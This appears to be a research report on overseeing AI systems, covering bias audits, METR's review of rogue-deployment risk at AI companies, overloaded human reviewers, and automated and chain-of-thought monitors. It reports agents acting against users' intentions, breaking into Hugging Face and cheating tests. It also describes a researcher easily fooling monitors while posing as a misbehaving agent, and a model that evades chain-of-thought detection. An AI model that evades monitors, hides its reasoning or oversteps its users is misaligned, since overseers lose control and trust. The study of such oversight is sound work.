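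A lower threshold would catch small changes sooner but produce more false alarms. Even at 2.8 standard deviations, an agency that checks 20 groups every working day will get about 25 false alarms a year. An alarm shows only that the refusal rate has changed, and that change may be correct if the claims have changed too. A bias that was present from the first day won't trigger an alarm, because it is already part of the normal rate.

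### METR's audits inside AI companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has received some of the deepest recent access. In May 2026 it published its first Frontier Risk Report, about the AI agents that companies use internally. These agents carry out tasks on their own using software tools, and METR wanted to know whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

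Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

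METR based these conclusions on several levels of access. It ran benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, and collected incidents from published documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a total of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A METR researcher also spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

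Outside-the-box information mattered most in judging whether monitoring a model's written reasoning would work. METR thought it probably would, partly because the companies had told it about their models' architecture. Their most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down, which would be very hard to establish from queries alone. METR also relied on statements that the companies hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which an outsider can't easily check.

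METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment of one model at public release. Agents can cause harm inside a company before the public knows the model exists, so an audit at release would come too late.

The companies kept some control over the evidence. METR wrote a private report for each of them, and they could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and free use of their models. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. METR is a third-party auditor by this definition, but it still needs a company's consent to work inside that company.

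Later reviews had more restrictive terms in some respects. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices the company lent them never left the premises.

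OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The review covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding that system while the evaluators worked.

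In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes evidence from unreleased models, staff polls and interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR acknowledging that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore can't check all the evidence behind those conclusions.

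### New York City's audit mandate

The AI companies agreed to METR's reviews voluntarily. New York City requires audits of some hiring software under Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

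In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers without these documents may still be complying, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance by producing a score that counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does this, and two employers with identical software can have different duties because they give its score different weight. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one.

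The audits often established little. Local Law 144 requires an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To show how much this matters, they calculated how selection rates could change if all those applicants belonged to one group. If a_sel of a group's a_app known applicants advanced and x applicants are of unknown race or sex, the group's true selection rate lies between a_sel / (a_app + x) and (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x).

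Suppose the example above also had 25 applicants of unknown sex. If all 25 were women, the women's rate would be 40/125, or 0.32, if none advanced and 65/125, or 0.52, if all did. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives a ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. In the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they resembled the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

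The source of the data was another weakness. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it. The pooled employers also often set different passing scores. Some audits used test data instead, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Gerchick and colleagues also found it hard to compare audits from 2023 and 2024, because without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a tool had changed. Some employers and auditors had overwritten the old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

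Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells bias audits, describe the findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff phoned test complaints in to the city's information line, and most never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found minimal non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations at the same companies.

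Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could investigate without one and rarely did. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

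Public agencies have similar discretion over what they disclose. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. If a benefits agency left its claims system off the list, an auditor working from that list wouldn't know to examine it.

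## Why does real-time oversight overload the people doing it?

No audit can guarantee that the benefits system will decide every claim correctly, so the agency relies on its caseworkers to stop wrongful refusals before the letters go out. Because the system is opaque, caseworkers have more outputs to check and each check takes longer.

With a learned model, nobody can rule out mistakes in any category of claims, so every output may need review, including the 1,650 payments and requests for evidence that the agency sends out unchecked each day. If the system instead followed written rules that engineers had verified, a caseworker could safely skip some checks.

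Each check also takes longer. The system's written reasons may leave out what drove a refusal, so a caseworker has to return to the documents and work out for herself whether the refusal is justified, which is much of the work the agency bought the system to avoid.

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers, or on mistakes they expected from the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops didn't measure which approach caught more errors, and looking for known weaknesses won't reveal unknown ones.

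Overseers can also check a random sample, an option that legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg mentions in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues). A reviewer who checks a tenth of the payments will learn roughly how often the system goes wrong, but she will stop at most a tenth of the wrong payments.

### How a queue grows

Suppose the agency decides to check all 1,650 other claims. A reviewer who needs 45 seconds per claim can check 80 an hour, so in theory three reviewers are enough, since together they can check 1,680 in a seven-hour day.

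In practice, claims arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. When several arrive together, some have to wait, and the reviewer can't use her earlier idle minutes to catch up. The simplest queue model has one reviewer, random arrivals, and review times that vary randomly around their average. If *a* claims arrive per hour, she is busy for a fraction u = a/80 of the time, and a claim waits on average u/(80 − a) hours before she opens it.

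| Claims per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 2.25 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 6.75 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | 14.25 minutes |
| 79 | 99% | 59.25 minutes |
| 80 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

When a reviewer's load rises from 72 to 76 claims an hour, the work increases by less than 6% but the wait more than doubles. If the agency divides the claims equally among three reviewers, each receives about 79 an hour. The average wait eventually reaches 41 minutes if unfinished claims carry over to the next day. A fourth reviewer would reduce the wait to about two minutes. Having the three share one queue would also shorten the wait, but they still couldn't review more than 240 claims an hour.

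Slower reviews can create a backlog just as extra claims can. If 76 claims arrive an hour and the reviewer needs 50 seconds for each instead of 45 because she has to reconstruct the system's reasons, she can finish only 72, and the backlog grows by four an hour.

The caseworkers who check refusals have no spare time either. Each receives ten refused claims an hour and, at six minutes a claim, can finish exactly ten. Even if she averaged five and a half minutes, claims would wait about an hour in the long run. At seven minutes, she would finish 60 of the day's 70 claims and start the next day with ten left over.

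### Reviews that get shorter

A manager may never see this backlog, because reviewers who can't work longer hours can spend less time on each claim. A reviewer who receives 100 claims an hour can keep up by cutting each review from 45 seconds to 36. The dashboard will still show that she reviewed every claim, so the agency will notice the change only if it checks review times or tests her accuracy.

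Time pressure also makes reviewers more likely to agree with the system. Suppose a caseworker can confirm a recommended refusal in five minutes but needs twelve to overturn one, because she has to explain her decision. Each refusal she overturns leaves her seven fewer minutes for other claims. She may also fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right, which EDPS lists among the reasons operators defer to a system.

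Management can add to this pressure in ways that more time alone wouldn't fix. EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, and their performance targets rewarded the number of notices they issued.

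### Vigilance and automation bias

People also find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one in six double jumps during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. Caseworkers also look for occasional errors among many correct results, though their attention may last longer because they read documents rather than watch a pointer.

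Boredom can be dangerous when the overseer has to act within seconds. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. EDPS notes that American investigators also criticised the design of Uber's system for doing too little to keep the driver watching the road.

Attentive experts can still make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment EDPS cites, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%.

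Pilots have shown the same tendency. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when an automated aid missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt, even though they had the information they needed to notice the aid's mistake.

Explanations don't reliably help. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. They were significantly less accurate when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The benefits system's short paragraph of reasons could also make a wrongful refusal look sound.

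Following a system that is usually right can be reasonable. Suppose the benefits system decides 95% of claims correctly and a caseworker working alone would decide 90% correctly. She would make fewer mistakes by always agreeing with it than by always following her own judgement, but her review would then add nothing. Her review is useful only if she can recognise some of the claims the system gets wrong, and opacity makes that harder.

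### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and cockpits. Designers automate a task because they think a machine can do it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. She pointed out that an operator can't verify in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She wrote, in a passage that EDPS quotes, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

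Bainbridge also observed that designers who don't know how to automate a task leave it to people, and these tasks are often the hardest. The operator has to take over when something unusual happens, but gets little practice while the machine is working normally. In the benefits case, caseworkers who used to decide claims from start to finish now mostly read the system's refusals. Staff hired later may never have decided a claim without the system.

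Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this kind of skill loss among Polish endoscopists who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the difference.

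### Alarm limits in control rooms

Process industries such as oil refining and chemicals have long had to decide how many alarms one person can handle. In the eleven minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms. EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, now publishes benchmarks for the average number of alarms an operator receives in normal operation. It rates fewer than one every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as probably too demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable.

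By these benchmarks, the caseworkers' rate of one refusal every six minutes looks manageable, but a reviewer's rate of 76 payments an hour is well above the limit. The comparison is rough because an alarm interrupts an operator who is also running a plant, whereas checking claims is the caseworker's whole job, and one claim may take longer to understand than one alarm. Engineers treat a high alarm rate as a fault in the system's design and fix it by removing or combining alarms rather than by telling operators to concentrate. The agency has no comparable limit on refusals per caseworker. It calculated six minutes a claim by dividing the working day by the number of claims, without considering how long a proper check takes.

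### Approving what coding agents do

Programmers who use AI coding agents now do a similar kind of oversight. These agents write software by editing files and running commands, often asking the programmer for permission before they run a command. In a 2025 survey cited by *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 31% of developers said they used AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% said they did.

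Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users of such agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. To find out whether reviewers notice dangerous commands, someone has to show them commands known to be dangerous.

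Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on a coding task, without telling them which part of their behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

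The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who was still being tested by then. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, a dangerous command got past six out of seven testers, which is hard to explain by an unusual sample alone.

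Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its agents, found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may have grown tired of the requests. The figures alone don't show which.

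Experienced programmers still keep some control over their agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers with at least three years' experience. These developers planned the work with their agents, supervised them closely and gave them only a few tasks at a time. They didn't always read the code, but they kept agents away from complex tasks and a product's core business logic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that oversight begins when developers configure an agent and plan its work, and continues as they verify the results.

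These developers avoid overload partly by controlling how much work reaches them. The agency's caseworkers can't send the system fewer claims or keep complicated ones away from it, and they see its work only after it has recommended a refusal. Evidence that skilled programmers can supervise a few agents on tasks they choose therefore offers little reassurance about a caseworker with 70 refusals to check.

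Even experienced programmers worry about missing problems when they review an agent's work. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven preferred to check the agent's work at important milestones, and two others preferred to check only when something risky or unexpected happened.

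### Can better design protect overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People lose practice when an agent does the work, and they become less able to judge it. Tired overseers then approve more of what they see. If a developer trains the next model on those approvals, the model may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without much thought. Their paper reviews other people's research without reporting a new experiment, and they present this feedback loop as a risk rather than something they have observed.

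They recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. An agent could also present a completed logical unit of work instead of asking about every step. Employers could schedule breaks, move staff between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. Employers could also stop rewarding speed and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving an output.

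Some evidence supports these ideas. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that made participants think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance on it. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Anthropic's figures are also consistent with the idea that people review work more carefully in larger units, since users reject far more plans than individual commands. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't prove this.

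Employers can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors, as airport security services do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If the benefits agency gave each caseworker two deliberately wrong refusals a day, she would see 40 in 20 working days. If she caught 20 of them, her true detection rate would probably lie between about 35% and 65%. The agency could look for a decline in detection over a day, or after months of checking the system's work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing better.

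These remedies take time, so without more staff or fewer claims they would increase the overload they are meant to relieve. The planted errors would take up about one of the caseworkers' combined 35 hours each day. If the caseworkers spent one day a week deciding claims without the system, the agency would need more than six of them to check the same number of refusals. If they had to reach their own decision before seeing the system's, and this took ten minutes a claim, the agency would need nine.

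Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as its plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects on people. That is a good reason not to assume that people will adapt, but the research doesn't yet show how much skill overseers lose over several years, or how much of that skill rotation would preserve.

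### Should oversight be the main safeguard?

Ben Green objects to relying on human overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can defend one by pointing to the person who checks it. They also help agencies and suppliers avoid accountability, sometimes by shifting blame onto that person.

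Overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, Green told the Financial Times, as quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). But his argument doesn't depend on workload. EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. More time wouldn't necessarily have changed either behaviour.

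Green acknowledges a case in which oversight worked better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who handled reports of child neglect used an algorithm to estimate the risk to each child, and they overrode many of its erroneous scores. They could compare each score with the details of the report, and their job was to weigh both. This is evidence against the view that people always defer to machines, but it doesn't show that the benefits agency's caseworkers would do as well with six minutes a claim.

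Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. For the benefits system, the agency would have to show how many wrongful refusals its caseworkers catch under realistic conditions, not just state that a caseworker confirms every refusal.

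Green's proposal is compatible with the remedies of Mitchell and colleagues, because the planted errors would supply the evidence he asks for. They disagree about what to do when the results are bad. If the caseworkers caught only 14% of the planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues would start by redesigning the work, while Green would have the agency justify using the system at all. The evidence favours Green, because radiologists, pilots and programmers have all missed errors they had the means to detect, and nobody has yet shown that better design would make overseers reliable enough to be the main protection against a flawed system.

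His alternative has gaps too. A public body's approval of the system in January may not prevent a wrongful refusal in June, and the body has to rely on audits with the limits described earlier. Its approval may also no longer apply in practice once the supplier changes the model or the agency doubles each caseworker's share of the claims. The agency would need to repeat the planted-error test after such changes and give each caseworker no more refusals than she could check properly during the test.

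## Can automated monitors relieve the human overseers?

When overseers have more to check than they can manage, organisations often use an automated monitor, a program that reads everything a system does and passes only the suspicious cases to people. The monitor is often another AI model. Companies that run AI agents have the most reason to use a monitor, because their agents act faster than anyone can read.

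### From an action to a stop

A monitor's designers decide what it reads, which might be only the system's actions or also its chain of thought. They also decide how often it checks and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used scores from 1 to 10 in its tests on AI agents. When a score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alert. A person then decides whether the alert is real and, if it is, stops the system.

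A low alert threshold catches more harm but produces more false alarms, so reviewers' capacity limits how low it can go. Alerts must also come early enough for reviewers to act. In one of the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues describe, an agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and forwards the stolen data at message 68. A monitor would have no harm to detect at message 1, and an alert at message 71 would come too late to stop the data from being forwarded.

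Some systems leave most of these decisions to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent can work without asking for permission at each step. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project. Before it does anything riskier, such as running a shell command, a model quickly checks whether to block the action, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If this first check would block the action, the same model checks again, reasoning in writing before it decides. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over.

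An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Under a new rule described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff must pause the activity that triggered a most-severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

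### When harm is rare

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 998,990 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Reviewing the alerts at two minutes each takes about 34 hours a day, which would fill the working days of nearly five people.

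If a share π of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share d of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones, then the share of alerts that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). Catching every harmful action would raise this share only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would raise it to almost 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 105,000.

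Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may also stop looking closely. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents and a reviewer who made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%. The reviewer missed 57% of the dangerous actions when every action was reviewed, but only 42% of them got through when the reviewer saw just the most suspicious 64% of actions. Turan assumed this rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that extra review can make a system less safe, but not when that happens.

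In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues that monitors that read chains of thought face a base-rate problem. He says that finding suspicious reasoning in one run afterwards is very different from raising useful alerts across millions of runs, and that nobody has solved this problem.

The problem is smaller where mistakes are common. Suppose 5% of the benefits system's 350 daily refusals are wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. It would raise about 47 alerts a day, of which 14 would be correct. The five caseworkers could then spend 44 minutes on each flagged refusal instead of six minutes on every refusal. But three or four wrongful refusals a day would go out without human review, and the agency would have to give up its rule that a person confirms every refusal.

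### Measured detection and false alarms

Anthropic tested its check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. However, the second look also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate after the second look could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

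At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a million harmless actions would produce 4,000 false alarms, which would take 133 hours to review. Anthropic avoids most of this work because a blocked agent usually finds another way without involving a person.

Anthropic reports that its automated check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands and did no worse in long sessions. Its paid testers had rejected only 13.6% of the same commands. This is good evidence that the check catches more than people who click through requests, but the commands were clearly dangerous, and careful reviewers might have caught many more of them than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. On 22 October 2026, it announced that it would make the automated check the default in most of its apps for new sessions on several paid plans.

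Outside tests have produced mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic reports that the share missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job. Of 142 actions that the testers judged dangerous, 115 (81%) went through. The figures imply that 51 of those 115 never reached the automated check, because the agent was allowed to act without one. The result also depends on what counts as dangerous when a request is ambiguous, which the testers decided using another Claude model and some human verification.

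Clearer rules can reduce both missed detections and false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested monitors on 2,643 agent actions. When the rules came with examples of what they did and didn't cover, one model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of 252 harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The actions were synthetic, and Beno works for a vendor of approval software. Even a 4.8% rate would mean 48,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

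Monitors that catch more problems often raise more false alarms too. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a test of automated code review in which telling the reviewing model to look for what the existing tests didn't cover raised the number of defects it caught from 33 to 67 out of 110. The instruction also raised the share of correct code it wrongly rejected by about 21 percentage points.

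Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that this score covers many thresholds nobody would use in practice. It also ignores when the alert comes. The best of the 17 set-ups that Pramod and colleagues tested scored 0.95 on harmful goals that users had split into harmless-looking requests. Yet every set-up was poor at raising its first alert between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal.

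### Monitors that read the chain of thought

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought may detect what the agent intends before it acts. *A False Average* (2026) tested such a monitor on three agents that wrote out their reasoning as they worked on programming tasks. The monitor caught every case in which an agent passed the tests by cheating, but it also flagged 8%, 26% and 8% of the agents' honest runs. The paper warns that average accuracy hides how much the monitor depends on what an agent writes.

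OpenAI had no chain-of-thought monitors running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day beforehand. Küsters, who wrote before OpenAI disclosed this, treated the incident as a failure of monitoring, although the monitors were off. But OpenAI's claim doesn't answer his base-rate objection, because it doesn't cover how many false alarms the same monitors would raise in ordinary use.

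This kind of monitoring may also become less effective with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. The model's system card, a longer safety report quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI deliberately pushed it to do so.

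OpenAI adds that its findings about evasion come largely from such deliberate tests, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, there could be fewer of them partly because misbehaviour had become harder to see.

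OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost", and says that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts worry more about later models. They fear that Astra's design, which reuses some of the model's layers for extra computation, will set a precedent and lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. A new architecture could also undermine METR's judgement in May that reading models' reasoning would probably work.

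Anthropic's check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and the check performed worse in tests that included them. Such a monitor can still catch a harmful action when the reasoning reveals nothing, but it is less useful when each action looks harmless and only the reasoning shows the agent's aim.

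### Checking the monitor

A monitor built on a learned model is itself opaque, so the agency has to test it, and this test has the same limits as the agency's test of the benefits system. The agency also has to repeat the test when the monitor or the benefits system changes, because a monitor that works well on one model may work badly on another.

Even so, an imperfect monitor can help, because a wrong refusal goes unflagged only when the benefits system and the monitor both make a mistake. If 5% of refusals are wrong and the monitor misses a fifth of those, 1% of all refusals are both wrong and unflagged.

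The agency can test the monitor with planted errors, just as it can test its caseworkers. If the monitor catches 95 of 100, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 89% and 98%. But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of the real cases in which an agent overstepped. The two sets involved different kinds of harm, so artificiality may explain only part of the gap.

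Using a different model as the monitor reduces the chance that both make the same mistake. Suppose the company with a million actions a day runs two monitors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and alerts a person only when both flag an action. If their errors are independent, they will catch about 90% of harmful actions and raise about one false alarm a day. If they make the same errors, the second monitor adds nothing. Models trained on similar data probably share some weaknesses, so the benefit should fall between these two cases.

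Asking the same model again is a weaker check. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that when a model writes a faulty code test, having it write more tests doesn't reliably expose the fault. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. The agents declared requests finished once their own tests passed, and reviewing the code didn't help them find the mistakes those tests had missed. When an outside check flagged a failed request and the agents got one chance to repair it, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The check gave the agents new information, which a second model's opinion may not do.

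People can also review a random sample of the cases that the monitor didn't flag. This is practical for the benefits agency, where about 1.2% of unflagged refusals would be wrong. Caseworkers who checked 30 a day, at six minutes each, would find about seven wrongful refusals in 20 working days. Random checks are almost useless for very rare harms. If the monitor missed one harmful action every two days, out of a million actions a day, a company that reviewed 1,000 unflagged actions a day would expect to find one about every 2,000 days.

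### Slowing or narrowing the system

An organisation can limit what the system does to what people can supervise, instead of relying on a monitor to keep up. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, recommend letting AI decide low-risk routine matters alone, requiring human supervision for moderate risks, and leaving high-risk decisions to people. This concentrates reviewers' time on the most serious cases, but the organisation must judge the risk correctly beforehand.

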